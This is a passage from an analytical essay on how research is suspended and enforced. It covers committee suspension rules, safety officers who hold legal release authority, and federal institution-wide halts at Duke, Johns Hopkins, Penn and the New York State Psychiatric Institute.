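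For animal research, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* places a similar restriction on officials and sets a stricter procedure for suspension. The committee may suspend an activity it approved if the work departs from the approved description. Suspension requires a majority vote of those present at a convened meeting with a quorum. On a nine-member committee with a quorum of five, three votes could be enough.

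Research funded by the Public Health Service (PHS), which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), must also follow the PHS Policy on animal care. As Southern Illinois University's *IACUC Policy 330* quotes it, the PHS Policy adds grounds for suspension, such as departing from the standard guide to laboratory animal care or from the institution's written assurance to the government.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has weaker legal authority to suspend research. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the NIH Guidelines apply to all such research at any organization that receives NIH support for it, even projects that NIH does not fund. But the Guidelines do not appear to contain a suspension clause like the ones for IRBs and IACUCs, so an IBC's power to stop an experiment usually has to come from the university's own policy.

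| Committee | Grounds for suspension | Vote | Who must hear about it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Departure from the board's requirements, or unexpected serious harm to participants | The suspension rule names none | The investigator, university officials and the federal department or agency; also the Food and Drug Administration for studies it regulates | The suspension rule names none |
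| IACUC | Departure from the approved description; the PHS Policy adds other grounds | Majority of a quorum at a convened meeting | The Department of Agriculture for species it regulates, and any federal funder; the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare for PHS-funded work | The suspension rule names none, but some universities allow one |
| IBC | Usually set by the university | Usually set by the university | Depends on university policy and the terms of NIH funding | Usually set by the university |

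Investigators have more procedural protection when a proposal is rejected than when approved research is suspended. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the general federal rule on human subjects, requires an IRB that rejects a proposal to give written reasons and a chance to respond. IACUCs have the same duty. For suspensions, the IRB rule requires reasons, but neither it nor the IACUC rule mentions a chance to respond. Yet interrupting a study halfway through can harm an investigator far more than refusing it at the start. UMBC's *Suspensions and Appeals of IACUC Decisions* fills this gap locally by allowing an appeal. An appeal should at least let the investigator correct a factual mistake, even if the committee still makes the final decision.

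The rules for IBCs may soon change. NIH began revising its biosafety oversight in September 2025, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. Comments are due by October 19. The policy would also cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions, and NIH says it wants to strengthen IBCs and make them more consistent with the other two kinds of committee. An IBC's approval would last at most three years, and the committee or its staff would have to check periodically that researchers were following its conditions. A university that failed to comply could lose NIH funding, so it would have good reason to let its IBC stop an experiment.

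### Stopping work without a suspension

An IACUC needs a quorum to suspend an activity, and animals may suffer before the members can meet. Danridge and Greer (2023), in *Suspended in Terminated Access*, present an invented case in which a technician twice put two male rabbits in the same cage, where they might have fought. The committee could not meet for a few weeks, so the attending veterinarian cut off the technician's access to the animal rooms. The technician was the only person in the laboratory trained for one procedure, so that procedure stopped.

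The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare and the Department of Agriculture both answered that this was not a suspension, because another trained person could have done the procedure and only a committee vote counts as a suspension. The effect on the laboratory may have been much the same. The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare added that universities must also report any other intervention that interrupts an activity because of noncompliance, even if they don't call it a suspension.

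Local policies often let individual officials stop research quickly. University of Maryland's *Suspension of Animal Use Activities* (2021) lets the institutional official, the senior administrator who answers for the animal program, halt or end any animal activity alone. The university's veterinarian can stop an activity immediately if the care is inadequate. For research on people, Marywood University's *Suspension or Termination* gives similar emergency authority to the provost or assistant provost. None of these people can approve a study that the committee has not approved.

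Investigators sometimes stop their own work. *Reportability of protocol suspensions* (2009) describes another invented case, in which an IACUC warned a prominent hamster researcher that one more violation would lead to suspension. After another significant violation, she blamed a technician and told the committee that she had already halted the animal work herself. The chairman thanked her. He planned to tell the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare but said that the Department of Agriculture did not need to know, because there had been no suspension.

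The two agencies agreed with him about the Department of Agriculture, which requires a report when an IACUC suspends an activity or when a facility has not fixed a significant problem by the deadline. But they added that the university had to inform the part of NIH funding the award. The researcher also could not charge the grant for animal work done without valid approval, although NIH expected the university to keep caring for the animals.

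The researcher behaves like the alternating party in Scholz's game, who evades, complies while the enforcer is strict, and later evades again. If the committee accepts a voluntary halt every time, she loses little by waiting until it summons her. Two of the column's respondents, Judy Daviau and Troy Wilkins, noted that a committee might want to carry out a threatened suspension to be consistent. They also thought her halt gave some hope she would comply in future. The committee could accept the halt and still set the conditions for restarting, so that she no longer decides when work resumes.

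### What happens after a suspension

A suspension can cause harm. Participants in a drug trial may need the treatment or a medical check, so Florida State University's *Suspension or Termination* provides for safety follow-up and for notifying current and former participants. Wadsworth's *Suspend the surgeries* responds to a case in which an investigator had operated on monkeys without approval, and the rest of the study was recording data after the surgery. If the committee stopped everything, the monkeys would have gone through the operations for nothing, so it had to consider whether it could suspend only part of the protocol.

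The committee that suspended the work normally decides when it resumes. Under UTHealth Houston's *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008), the IRB's main choices after a suspension related to risk are to reinstate approval, reinstate it with conditions, or continue the suspension. CITI Program's *Essentials for IACUC Members*, a widely used training course, teaches that only the IACUC can reverse its own suspension. Reinstatement with conditions allows a gradual step back down the pyramid. For example, an investigator might resume with a monitor present, then work without one after six months without problems.

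Universities report formal suspensions to federal agencies, but a count of those suspensions would understate how often universities stop research. It would not include the technician who lost access to the rabbits or the hamster researcher who halted her own study. If a university settles nearly every case without a formal suspension, its low number of suspensions could mean that its committee is persuasive or that the committee avoids suspensions because it fears the paperwork. For biosafety, the NIH draft would make this easier to study by requiring universities to post IBC minutes and incident reports publicly for at least five years.

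### Hierarchy and law compared

Eastern's framework offers more measures than any federal rule does. A dean or president can freeze funds, restrict purchases or begin dismissal, while federal rules mostly let a committee approve research, require changes to it, withhold approval or suspend it. The committee can impose other penalties only if the university allows it to, as the chairman in the hamster case reminded his colleagues.

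Eastern's ladder is weak because someone has to choose to take each step and can be talked out of it without leaving a record. Federal law limits that discretion. A provost cannot approve research that an IRB has refused, and some animal welfare problems must be escalated. An IACUC inspects the animal facilities every six months and sets deadlines for correcting the problems it finds. If a deadline is missed and a significant problem remains, the committee must report it to the government within 15 business days.

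A committee with legal authority is still part of the university's hierarchy. The university's chief executive appoints the IACUC's members, most of whom are the investigator's colleagues, and an institutional official decides on corrective action after a suspension. The duty to report a suspension may also make a committee reluctant to vote for one, because the report exposes the whole university to questions about its animal program.

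Neither kind of ladder is reliably fast. A chemistry professor at Eastern objected that a serious hazard could not wait for a committee to assemble, and an IACUC that lacks a quorum causes the same delay. Both ladders need someone who can stop work the same day, such as a veterinarian, a provost or a safety office that controls the door cards.

None of these accounts compares similar laboratories under the two kinds of ladder, so it is hard to say which produces better compliance. The coordinators' experience with third warning letters showed that closure threats have worked at a university where scientists evidently believed them. A legal power helps mainly by making the threat harder for a senior colleague to cancel.

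### One unapproved procedure, rung by rung

*What's in store for a whistleblower?* (Silverman, 2020) describes an invented case that shows how the measures fit together. A graduate student reminds his professor that a procedure on a rat needs the IACUC's approval. The professor tells him to perform it anyway or find another laboratory. The student performs it, and a few months later he writes an anonymous letter to the committee.

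The committee starts with conversation, since it has to look into the complaint anyway. If the professor had thought that an existing approval covered the procedure, an explanation could be enough, but he denies that the procedure happened. The student admits performing it, but the rat is long gone, so the committee has little to examine.

If the committee confirms the student's account, it can tell the professor that nobody may repeat the procedure until he applies for approval, and then review the application. If the procedure is humane and useful, the committee should approve it, whatever it thinks of the professor. Retraining would do little for him, because he had been told about the requirement and ignored it. The student does need to know whom to call next time, before he handles the rat.

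A written warning and closer monitoring come next. Two respondents to the case, Christine Boehm and Kristina Pugh, suggest checking the professor's other work, since someone who overlooks one approval may have overlooked others. Under a framework like Eastern's, the incident would already be very serious because it was intentional. If PHS rules apply, the university must also promptly report the confirmed violation to the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, even though the professor has received only a warning.

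If a veterinarian later finds a second rat in pain after the same procedure, she should treat it and stop the procedure that day, without waiting to see whether the warning works. If the professor has an explanation, he can give it after the animal is safe.

Committee members without a conflict of interest then meet to consider suspension. The committee never approved the procedure, so it has no approval to suspend. But if the rat belonged to an approved study, the work has departed from the approved description, and the committee can suspend that study or perhaps part of it. The institutional official reviews the reasons, takes corrective action and reports to the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare. The Animal Welfare Act does not cover rats bred for research, so the Department of Agriculture does not receive a report, as it would for a hamster.

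If the professor accepts supervision and follows the protocol, the committee can restore his approval with conditions and later lift them. If he carries on regardless, the committee has no federal powers left to use. The university's ordinary hierarchy decides whether he keeps his funds, his students or his job, with the same reluctance that Huising and Silbey found at Eastern.

In Silverman's case, the student is punished before the professor. The professor suspects someone else wrote the anonymous letter but still tells the student to find another mentor. The university's bylaws give accused faculty a right to know their accuser, and the IACUC's chair believes protection from reprisals covers only whistleblowers who identify themselves. The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare disagreed and said the protection should cover anonymous reporters too.

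The committee knows about the procedure and the threat only because of the student, and other students will notice what happens to him. Jon Reuter and Sara Hashway, who also responded to the case, suggest that the department chair work with the committee to help the student find a better laboratory. The university should do this as soon as it learns of the reprisal, since he could lose his place long before the committee votes on the professor's study.

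## Officers with legal duties of their own

A university that lets its safety office lock a laboratory can take that power back after one influential professor complains. Some laws make this harder by requiring the organization to appoint someone to a safety role and giving that person duties the employer cannot waive. Under the strongest of these laws, the person has release authority, which means a product or activity cannot legally go ahead until they certify it.

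### Four versions of the role

#### The radiation safety officer

Hospitals need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state agency to use radioactive materials on patients. The NRC's *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires the hospital's management to appoint a radiation safety officer, who agrees in writing to be responsible for carrying out the radiation protection program. Management must give the officer enough authority, time, resources and "organizational freedom" to identify safety problems, recommend or start corrections, stop unsafe operations and check that the corrections happened.

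The radiation safety officer can begin with advice and still halt a procedure the same afternoon. She doesn't have to wait for a quorum, which an animal care committee needs before it can suspend a study. She may delegate tasks to associate officers, but not her authority or responsibility. The hospital must put her powers in writing. Under the NRC's *§ 35.2024 Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs*, it must keep that document and her signed agreement for as long as it holds the licence.

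Similar officers work outside hospitals. NRC guidance quoted in the Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?* tells manufacturers that the officer "needs independent authority to stop operations". The guidance accepts that an officer whose organization is licensed for many kinds of work cannot be an expert in all of it, but she needs to understand most of it in general terms.

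#### The responsible official

American laboratories that hold select agents, such as Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, must register with the government and designate a responsible official. According to the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), the government must approve this person after a security risk assessment. The official must be physically present at the institution, not just available by phone or video. The official must also make sure that someone inspects every registered room each year, and that the institution corrects any problems and documents the corrections.

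A registration covers particular agents, activities and places. Before a scientist can add a new agent, activity or place, the official must apply for and receive the government's approval. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* allows only one official at a time, although approved alternates can stand in when she is away.

The regulation requires the official to have the "authority and control" to ensure compliance and leaves the institution to provide them, but it does not explicitly say that she may stop an experiment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that an institution that gives its official too little authority has failed in one of its own primary responsibilities. An official whose provost overrules her can therefore point out that the provost may be putting the institution in violation.

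#### The qualified person

In the European Union, a company must have at least one qualified person to get an authorization to manufacture medicines. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the qualified person certifies in a register that each batch meets the law and the terms on which regulators approved the medicine. Each batch imported from outside the EU must normally also undergo full testing inside the EU.

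A qualified person usually needs a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, covering 12 basic subjects from organic chemistry to toxicology. She also needs two years of practical experience in testing medicines at an authorized manufacturer, or less after a longer degree. Depending on the country, the national authority must register or approve her, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*.

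The directive makes her responsible "without prejudice to" her relationship with the company, so she remains answerable to the company as well. The company must enable her to do the job, for example by giving her the facilities she needs.

The EU has adopted a replacement, which InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026) lists as Directive 2026/2649. Most of the reform applies from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. The new directive keeps the role, and *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the qualification requirements move to an annex but are not much easier to meet.

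#### The chemical hygiene officer

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan and assign a chemical hygiene officer. The standard defines the officer as an employee qualified by training or experience to provide technical guidance on developing and carrying out the plan. It does not give the officer the power to stop work, and it lets the employer decide the officer's rank.

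But the plan must specify which laboratory operations need prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates. A university could designate the chemical hygiene officer and require her approval before anyone uses t-butyllithium, the chemical in the UCLA fire. She would then have a limited release authority, but only because the university chose to give it to her.

### What the laws protect

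| | Radiation safety officer | Responsible official | Qualified person | Chemical hygiene officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Management appoints; the officer accepts in writing | The institution designates; the government approves | The company appoints; the national authority registers or approves | The employer assigns |
| Qualifications | Training and experience set by the NRC | Knowledge of the rules and a security assessment | A science degree and practical experience | Training or experience |
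| Power to stop or release | Can stop unsafe operations | Must have authority to ensure compliance | Certifies every batch | None, unless the employer adds it |
| If the employer replaces the officer | Normally needs a licence amendment | Must notify the government at once and have an approved replacement | Must notify the authority at once if the change is unexpected | No special rule |
| Personal liability | The NRC can act against deliberate misconduct | Civil penalties for violations | Possible suspension during disciplinary proceedings; other penalties depend on national law | None specific to the role |
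| Access to the regulator | No special channel in the appointment rule | Must report some incidents directly | Keeps a register open to inspectors | No special channel |

None of these rules guarantees the officer her job. General laws against retaliation may help her if she reports a violation, but she would still have to prove why her employer dismissed her. The rules on replacement mostly protect the post, because they make it awkward for the employer to leave it empty or fill it with someone unsuitable.

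This protection is strongest for select agents. If the responsible official resigns after a dispute, the institution must tell the government immediately and may keep possessing or using the agents only if it appoints another approved person. A hospital has somewhat more flexibility, because a qualified stand-in can act as radiation safety officer for up to 60 days a year. If a medicines company already employs a second qualified person, losing the first need not stop production.

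Having a second qualified person also creates a possible loophole. The directive's articles on the role do not say that a batch refused by one qualified person must stay refused, so a manager could ask the other to look at it. That might be a reasonable way to resolve a technical disagreement, or a way to find the more lenient of the two. If the second person had to record the first one's objection beside the certification, an inspector could tell which it was.

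### Why a legal duty makes refusal easier

Suppose a production manager wants to ship a batch of an injectable medicine on Friday, but the record of one sterilization cycle has a gap. An adviser who objects is choosing to try to hold up the batch, and the manager may try to change her mind. A qualified person can say that she has to certify the batch before it ships and cannot do so with the gap. The manager may still be annoyed, but he cannot sign for her and has less reason to take the refusal as a personal attack.

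Here is a simple way to see the effect. Let s be the cost to the officer of refusing, mainly in damaged relationships. Let v be how much she would mind having released a bad batch, and e the personal penalty she would expect if she did. If she thinks there is a probability h that the batch is bad, she refuses when

h(v + e) > s.

The lowest probability at which she refuses is therefore about s/(v + e). The numbers below are invented.

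| Officer's position | s | v | e | Refuses when the chance of a bad batch exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser whose objection looks personal | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| A legal duty but no personal penalty | 4 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| A legal duty and a moderate penalty | 4 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| A legal duty and a severe penalty | 4 | 20 | 380 | 1% |

In this example, giving the officer a legal duty makes her much firmer, even without any threat of punishment. This is one way to address the problem, in Scholz's game, of an inspector who is never strict because her manager listens to professors. The manager has less to gain by pressuring her if the law requires her to refuse.

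People also take her advice more seriously. The production manager has a reason to ask in advance what records she will need, since finding out on Friday would be expensive. She can explain, train and negotiate like a cooperative inspector, and people will listen partly because they need her signature later. Ayres and Braithwaite made the same argument for the "benign big gun", but here the strong measure is a routine decision about one batch, so she can use it without anyone having to decide that the manager is a bad person.

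The four roles affect the choice between persuasion and sanction differently, largely because the consequences of doing nothing differ. An uncertified batch stays in the warehouse. An unsafe radiation procedure continues unless the radiation safety officer intervenes, so she still needs some courage to act. The chemical hygiene officer has to persuade someone else to intervene, and may have only a written report to rely on.

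The government, rather than the responsible official, holds the most severe sanction. If it suspends a registration, the institution must immediately stop all use of the agents the order covers. The official can truthfully tell a professor that hiding a problem could stop his colleagues' work as well as his own. This warning may be persuasive, but it may also make people afraid to tell her things.

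Her reporting duties add to this difficulty. For example, if a method that should have killed a pathogen fails and she cannot determine why, she must report the failure immediately. A biosafety officer who knew the laboratory well might have preferred to work out the problem privately first. The regulations require everyone with access to report events such as a release, a theft or an altered inventory to her, which partly makes up for the information she could lose. People can still stay silent, but doing so violates their own duty to report.

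### Do officers use these powers?

A law can give a safety officer the power to stop work, but the officer may still be unwilling to use it. At UCLA, the chemical safety officer sent the professor a list of findings, and the work continued. A radiation safety officer who found an equally serious hazard could have stopped the procedure, but she might well have just sent a list of findings too.

Eastern's radiation staff and biosafety officers had similar formal powers but very different success with researchers, so the powers alone do not explain the radiation staff's results. A legal duty may still have given the radiation staff recourse when a professor refused to listen, but this comparison cannot show how much it helped, because both groups had formal powers.

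The records that these laws require would not settle the question either. A medicines company's register must list the batches that the qualified person certified, but a batch she persuaded the company to discard might not appear in it. The responsible official's inspection records are more useful because they must include the problems found and the corrections. A regulator could compare them with laboratory logs to see whether work continued while a serious problem remained.

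### Personal liability

An officer who could lose her career over one bad decision may refuse too often. In the example above, suppose holding a batch does 5 units of harm to patients and the company, while releasing a bad one does 100. They would do best if the officer held a batch whenever the chance of a defect exceeded 5 percent. With a moderate penalty she is still slightly too lenient, but with a severe penalty she holds even batches with a 2 percent chance of being bad. Patients may then go without a medicine that was almost certainly safe.

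A better penalty would depend on what the officer knew. The NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct targets people who knowingly cause a violation or submit false information, so an officer who makes an honest mistake has less to fear from it. Penalizing knowingly false certifications more heavily than mistaken ones would preserve most of the deterrent and give officers less reason to refuse to certify anything. But the two can be hard to tell apart, because an officer can avoid knowing something by not asking.

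The rules for select agents allow civil penalties against individuals even for violations that aren't deliberate. That may be defensible for pathogens that could cause an epidemic, where being too lenient would do much more harm. But the risk of a personal penalty also gives sensible people a reason to turn down the officer's job.

Liability can also make the officer a convenient person to blame. A hospital could appoint a radiation safety officer, give her no staff, ignore her recommendations and point to her signature after an accident. The NRC's rules offer her some protection. They require the hospital to give her adequate time and resources, and both she and management must sign the written description of her authority. The hospital also keeps the duty to ensure safe work, which it carries out through her.

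These documents help an officer most before she accepts the post, because she has much less bargaining power afterward. A candidate can ask how many hours she will have and whom she can call to halt a treatment at night, and refuse the post until she gets an answer. If an officer's requests for staff go unanswered, she should at least put them in writing, since investigators may later have to decide whether she or management neglected the program.

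A subtler risk is that naming an officer will make everyone else less careful. A PI may decide that safety is now the responsible official's job, much as faculty at Eastern let coordinators deal with their violations. The scientist who runs the experiment should remain responsible alongside the officer.

### The officer still works for the employer

Even when the law gives an officer duties of her own, her employer decides her salary, her promotion and the size of her staff. The factory auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, even though, unlike her, they did not depend on a single factory for their whole income. An employer can also get rid of a troublesome qualified person without dismissing her, by leaving her without an assistant until she resigns.

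The directive lets the holder of the manufacturing authorization act as the qualified person, if he has the qualifications. In a small firm, the owner who would lose money by discarding a batch could be the person who decides whether to release it. The role then gives patients no independent check on him, even if he is honest and knows the product better than anyone.

The government could pay the officers. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would make the officer more like a resident inspector, and staff might tell her less. A middle course is for the employer to keep paying her, with limits on how it can use the power this gives it. The government already approves the responsible official and must be told when she leaves. It could also interview her then and ask whether anyone had pressed her to ignore a problem. An employer that expected this interview would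 have a reason to treat her fairly.

A hospital or an AI developer could create a similar role through internal policy, but the executives who wrote the policy could also repeal it.

### When the signature becomes routine

Suppose a qualified person certifies 500 batches a year and only five have a serious defect. She makes more than two certifications every working day, and 99 of every 100 batches should be certified, so her attention will probably drift at times. She also relies on records that other people produced, so even a careful review may miss a test that someone did badly.

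The signatures Eastern collected from its PIs did not mean the PIs knew the safety system. A qualified person's signature should mean more, because she has relevant training, checks a specific batch and can refuse to sign. Inspectors can also compare her register with the factory's records, which the company must keep available for at least five years.

Some medicines get a second check that does not depend on her. For live vaccines and certain other products, a compromise text of the new directive published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) lets EU countries require an official laboratory to test samples from each batch before release. The laboratory normally has 30 days, or 60 if it needs them. This is slow and would be excessive for painkillers, but it makes sense for a vaccine given to healthy infants.

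A laboratory experiment usually cannot wait 30 days, and there may be no sample to send away. The select agent rules instead rely on the official being on site, on yearly inspections, and on the people who do the work. The official must make sure these people have the numbers of two government hotlines where they can report safety concerns anonymously. A student who sees the official sign off a room that nobody inspected can call a hotline without going through her, the PI or the university.

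## Federal suspensions of research across a whole institution

When the government suspends a select agent registration, it stops work only on the agents the order covers. The government can stop far more work when it suspends research on people, because all of a university's federally funded human studies depend on a single agreement.

### One agreement for thousands of studies

Before a university can do human research with federal money, it must promise the government in writing to protect the participants. This promise is called an assurance. Large institutions used to hold a multiple project assurance, which the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes as an agreement pledging compliance. The current version is the Federalwide assurance. Columbia University has posted one in which a senior official signs for the whole institution and the institution promises to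 rely only on registered IRBs.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, can restrict or suspend an institution's assurance. A suspension stops every federally supported human study at the institution, including the well-run ones, whereas an institutional review board that suspends its approval stops only one study. The Food and Drug Administration has a narrower power, the clinical hold, which stops trials of particular experimental products.

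### Johns Hopkins, 2001

After the death of Ellen Roche, a volunteer who had inhaled hexamethonium, OHRP sent a team to Johns Hopkins from July 16 to 18, 2001. The team read files on more than 60 studies and met 21 IRB members. OHRP (2001) told the university that routine online searches and recent textbooks would have revealed the link between hexamethonium and lung damage. The first volunteer to inhale it had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The investigators gave it to others before those symptoms cleared up and before telling the IRB about them.

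The team also found a problem with how Hopkins reviewed new research in general. Federal rules allow a shorter "expedited" review for some low-risk research, but a full committee must discuss everything else. At Hopkins, subcommittees looked at new studies, and the full committees did not discuss most of them. The medical school's IRBs had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

On July 19 OHRP suspended the assurance, which covered seven institutions. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that the suspension affected 2,400 current studies, with at least 15,000 patients and volunteers. Researchers could not enroll anyone new without OHRP's approval, and people already enrolled could continue only if that was in their best interests.

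Hopkins sent a plan two days later, and on July 22, three days after the suspension began, OHRP restored the assurance with restrictions. Studies eligible for expedited review could resume, as could those that a full committee had properly discussed within the past year. The rest stayed suspended until a full committee approved them. Hopkins also planned to add another IRB and had to send monthly progress reports.

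The IRBs now had to review many studies quickly, and some of the reviews were poor. In October OHRP complained that one committee had approved cancer trials on July 23 without an oncologist present, although the chair had said they wished one were there. On July 24, a committee approved a study after the investigator pointed out that the members did not have the whole protocol. One member thought the consent form was inaccurate but "not worth holding up the study to fix". OHRP praised the reviews at Bayview, the Hopkins hospital whose IRB had approved the asthma study.

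### Duke, 1999

Two years earlier, the government had suspended research at Duke University Medical Center, though no participant's death had prompted it. OHRP's predecessor, the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), made a rare random visit to Duke in December 1998. The Cancer Letter's *NIH Orders Duke Medical Center To Stop Enrollment In Human Research Studies* (1999) uses OPRR's letters to reconstruct what followed.

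The first letter listed 22 deficiencies or concerns. OPRR required quarterly reports and stopped new enrollment in any study whose IRB file lacked the grant application or did not match it. Duke suspended enrollment in 11 projects. In February OPRR told Duke that its plan to fix the other problems was incomplete. Duke sent two more reports, but OPRR found that Duke still lacked a working second IRB and a full-time IRB administrator. OPRR also wanted two grants office officials off the IRB because of their conflict of interest, but they had voted at three meetings early in 1999.

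OPRR suspended Duke's assurance on May 10. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999), this stopped about 2,000 experiments for four days, until Duke produced a plan that OPRR accepted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rescinds Suspension of Research at Duke* reports that 274 of these studies stayed on hold until an IRB reviewed them again, and that the medical center remained on probation.

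Duke called the problems administrative and said no patients had been harmed. Even if that is true, Roche's death shows why an agency might act before it finds an injury. The IRB that approved the asthma study had never discussed it at a full meeting, and a discussion might have led someone to ask for more evidence that the chemical was safe.

### The New York State Psychiatric Institute, 2023

OHRP took almost two years to restrict research across the New York State Psychiatric Institute. In July 2021 the institute's IRB learned that a participant in a depression trial had died by suicide. The participant had been taking antidepressants, which the approved protocol did not allow, so the researchers tapered the participant off them to make enrollment possible. Neither the protocol nor the consent form mentioned tapering. The participant was later assigned to a placebo.

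OHRP's *New York State Psychiatric Institute* (2023) gives the sequence that followed:

- In August 2021 the IRB suspended enrollment in the trial.
- In October the National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the trial, suspended human research under three other grants, except for work needed to keep participants safe.
- By late November the IRB had suspended five of the investigator's studies, and OHRP was about to visit.
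- In December OHRP extended its investigation to all HHS-funded studies at the institute.
- In 2022 the institute hired an outside organization to audit its NIH-funded research, as NIH required.

The audits and the institute's own monitoring kept finding problems in other investigators' studies. On June 12, 2023, the institute told its investigators that it was pausing all human research, whoever paid for it. OHRP restricted the assurance 11 days later. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital* reports that 417 studies stopped.

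HHS lifted the restriction on January 10, 2025, more than 18 months after imposing it. The institute agreed to use outside IRBs while it rebuilt its own. Before a study could recruit anyone, an external board had to approve a report on whether the team was ready. Monitors would then check each study after it enrolled its first participant, after the third, and six months after the first. If the outside firm reviewing the monitors' reports had concerns, the investigator would have to stop enrollment immediately. When HHS closed the investigation in April 2025, it expected monthly reports at least through December 2026.

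### The University of Pennsylvania, 2000

Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in September 1999 in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. The institute stopped the trial at once, according to Penn Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy Responds to FDA* (2000). The FDA inspected the institute from November to January and found serious deficiencies in how it oversaw the trial.

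On January 21, 2000, the FDA (2000) placed eight of the institute's applications to test experimental treatments on clinical hold. The agency reasoned that a sponsor that had supervised one trial badly might be supervising the others badly too. To get the holds lifted, the institute had to describe who would monitor each trial and how. It also had to review every study and either confirm that the investigators had followed the rules or report what had gone wrong and how the institute had corrected the problems.

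BioCentury's *FDA blisters U Penn researchers* (2000) reported that in March the FDA completely rejected the institute's response to its inspection findings and extended the hold indefinitely. In May the university limited the institute to animal and laboratory research. A year after the hold began, the institute planned to drop six of the eight trials and seek permission to restart two, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001). The provost explained that many of the trials no longer had a scientific justification.

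The hold left the rest of Penn's human research alone, but it lasted far longer than the suspensions at Duke and Hopkins.

### How well the cases fit the pyramid

| Case | What prompted it | Earlier steps | Main halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, 1999 | Slow correction of poor oversight | Two critical letters, required reports, limited stops on enrollment | About 2,000 studies for four days, 274 of them for longer |
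| Penn, 2000 | A death and poor oversight of the trial | The institute's own halt, then an inspection | Eight applications for over a year |
| Johns Hopkins, 2001 | A death and missing committee review | A critical letter nine months before | About 2,400 studies for three days or more |
| Psychiatric Institute, 2023 | A suicide, then problems in many studies | Suspended studies and grants, audits, the institute's own pause | 417 studies; restriction lasted over 18 months |

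The Duke case fits the theory best. OPRR explained what was wrong, imposed a limited restriction, repeated its criticisms, and moved to the top of the pyramid only after five months of slow progress. Duke then produced an acceptable plan within a week.

Hopkins had less warning. In October 2000 OHRP told it that continuing review must be "substantive and meaningful", and criticized conflicts of interest and consent forms. Hopkins replied on December 28. OHRP had not answered when it suspended the assurance almost seven months later. OHRP's defense was that the reply did not reveal how rarely full committees discussed new studies, which its team learned only by visiting. That justifies a strong response to what the team found, but a regulator that leaves a letter unanswered for months gives an institution little reason to treat its criticism as urgent.

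At the Psychiatric Institute, the IRB and the agencies first stopped the studies they had specific reasons to distrust. This spared other research but left other investigators' participants at risk while the evidence accumulated. The FDA also sent the institute's IRB a warning letter in March 2024 (*New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB*, 2024), more than a year after the inspection it described and nine months after OHRP had restricted the institute's assurance. Because it was dealing with both agencies, the institute received one of the mildest measures in the pyramid after one of the most severe.

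#### Was the threat credible?

Before 1999, few universities seem to have expected a suspension. The Cancer Letter counted only four orders to halt enrollment in the previous decade, two of them in the past year. The director of another cancer center called the Duke order "a total shock".

Hopkins should have taken the threat of suspension seriously after Duke's research was suspended. Stanford at least reviewed its record-keeping, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Duke research ban echoes around U.S* (1999). But two years later, OHRP found several of the same faults at Hopkins that OPRR had found at Duke: inadequate continuing review, poor minutes and too few IRBs for the volume of research. Shimshack and Ward found that industrial plants respond strongly when a regulator fines a neighbor, but the Hopkins case suggests that even a well-publicized sanction may not reach the people who run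 an IRB, or may not persuade them that they have the same problem.

OHRP is also a small office. Babb's *Regulating Human Research* describes 22 employees overseeing more than 10,000 IRBs, usually auditing one only after learning of a problem. In a press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a former head of OHRP's compliance division estimated that the Psychiatric Institute investigation took 60 to 70 percent of the division's time. The office can manage only one or two such cases at once, so it has little chance of using a sanction as severe as an institution-wide suspension.

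OHRP has since weakened. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP—Tackles Oversight After 'Unchecking the Box'* (2026) reports that the office lost staff, including its director, after the layoffs and hiring freeze of 2025. An IRB that knows this may reasonably conclude that a visit from the office is unlikely.

#### Stepping down

OPRR and OHRP restored the assurances at Duke and Hopkins based on the institutions' plans. They could hardly have waited for results while thousands of studies were halted, but the rushed reviews at Hopkins show what can go wrong when an institution has to prove itself quickly. The Psychiatric Institute's later checks on each study's first and third participants were better, because they would catch researchers who did not follow a good plan.

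The improvement at Duke may not have lasted. Medscape Medical News' *Grants to Duke Suspended Amid Concern for Patient Safety* reports that Michael Carome, who wrote OPRR's letters to Duke, said a 2018 letter about compliance problems there was "really reminiscent" of 1998 and 1999. But two sets of problems almost 20 years apart do not show that the suspension failed.

### What universities did in response

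According to Babb, the scandals and enforcement actions of the late 1990s changed how universities ran their IRBs. Until then, a faculty volunteer usually chaired the committee with help from one clerical assistant. Institutions with a lot of federal funding then hired professional staff, who came to make many of the routine decisions. By 2007, more than half the respondents in one survey had at least three full-time staff in their IRB office. Academic medical centers were spending a median of $781,224 a year on their IRBs.

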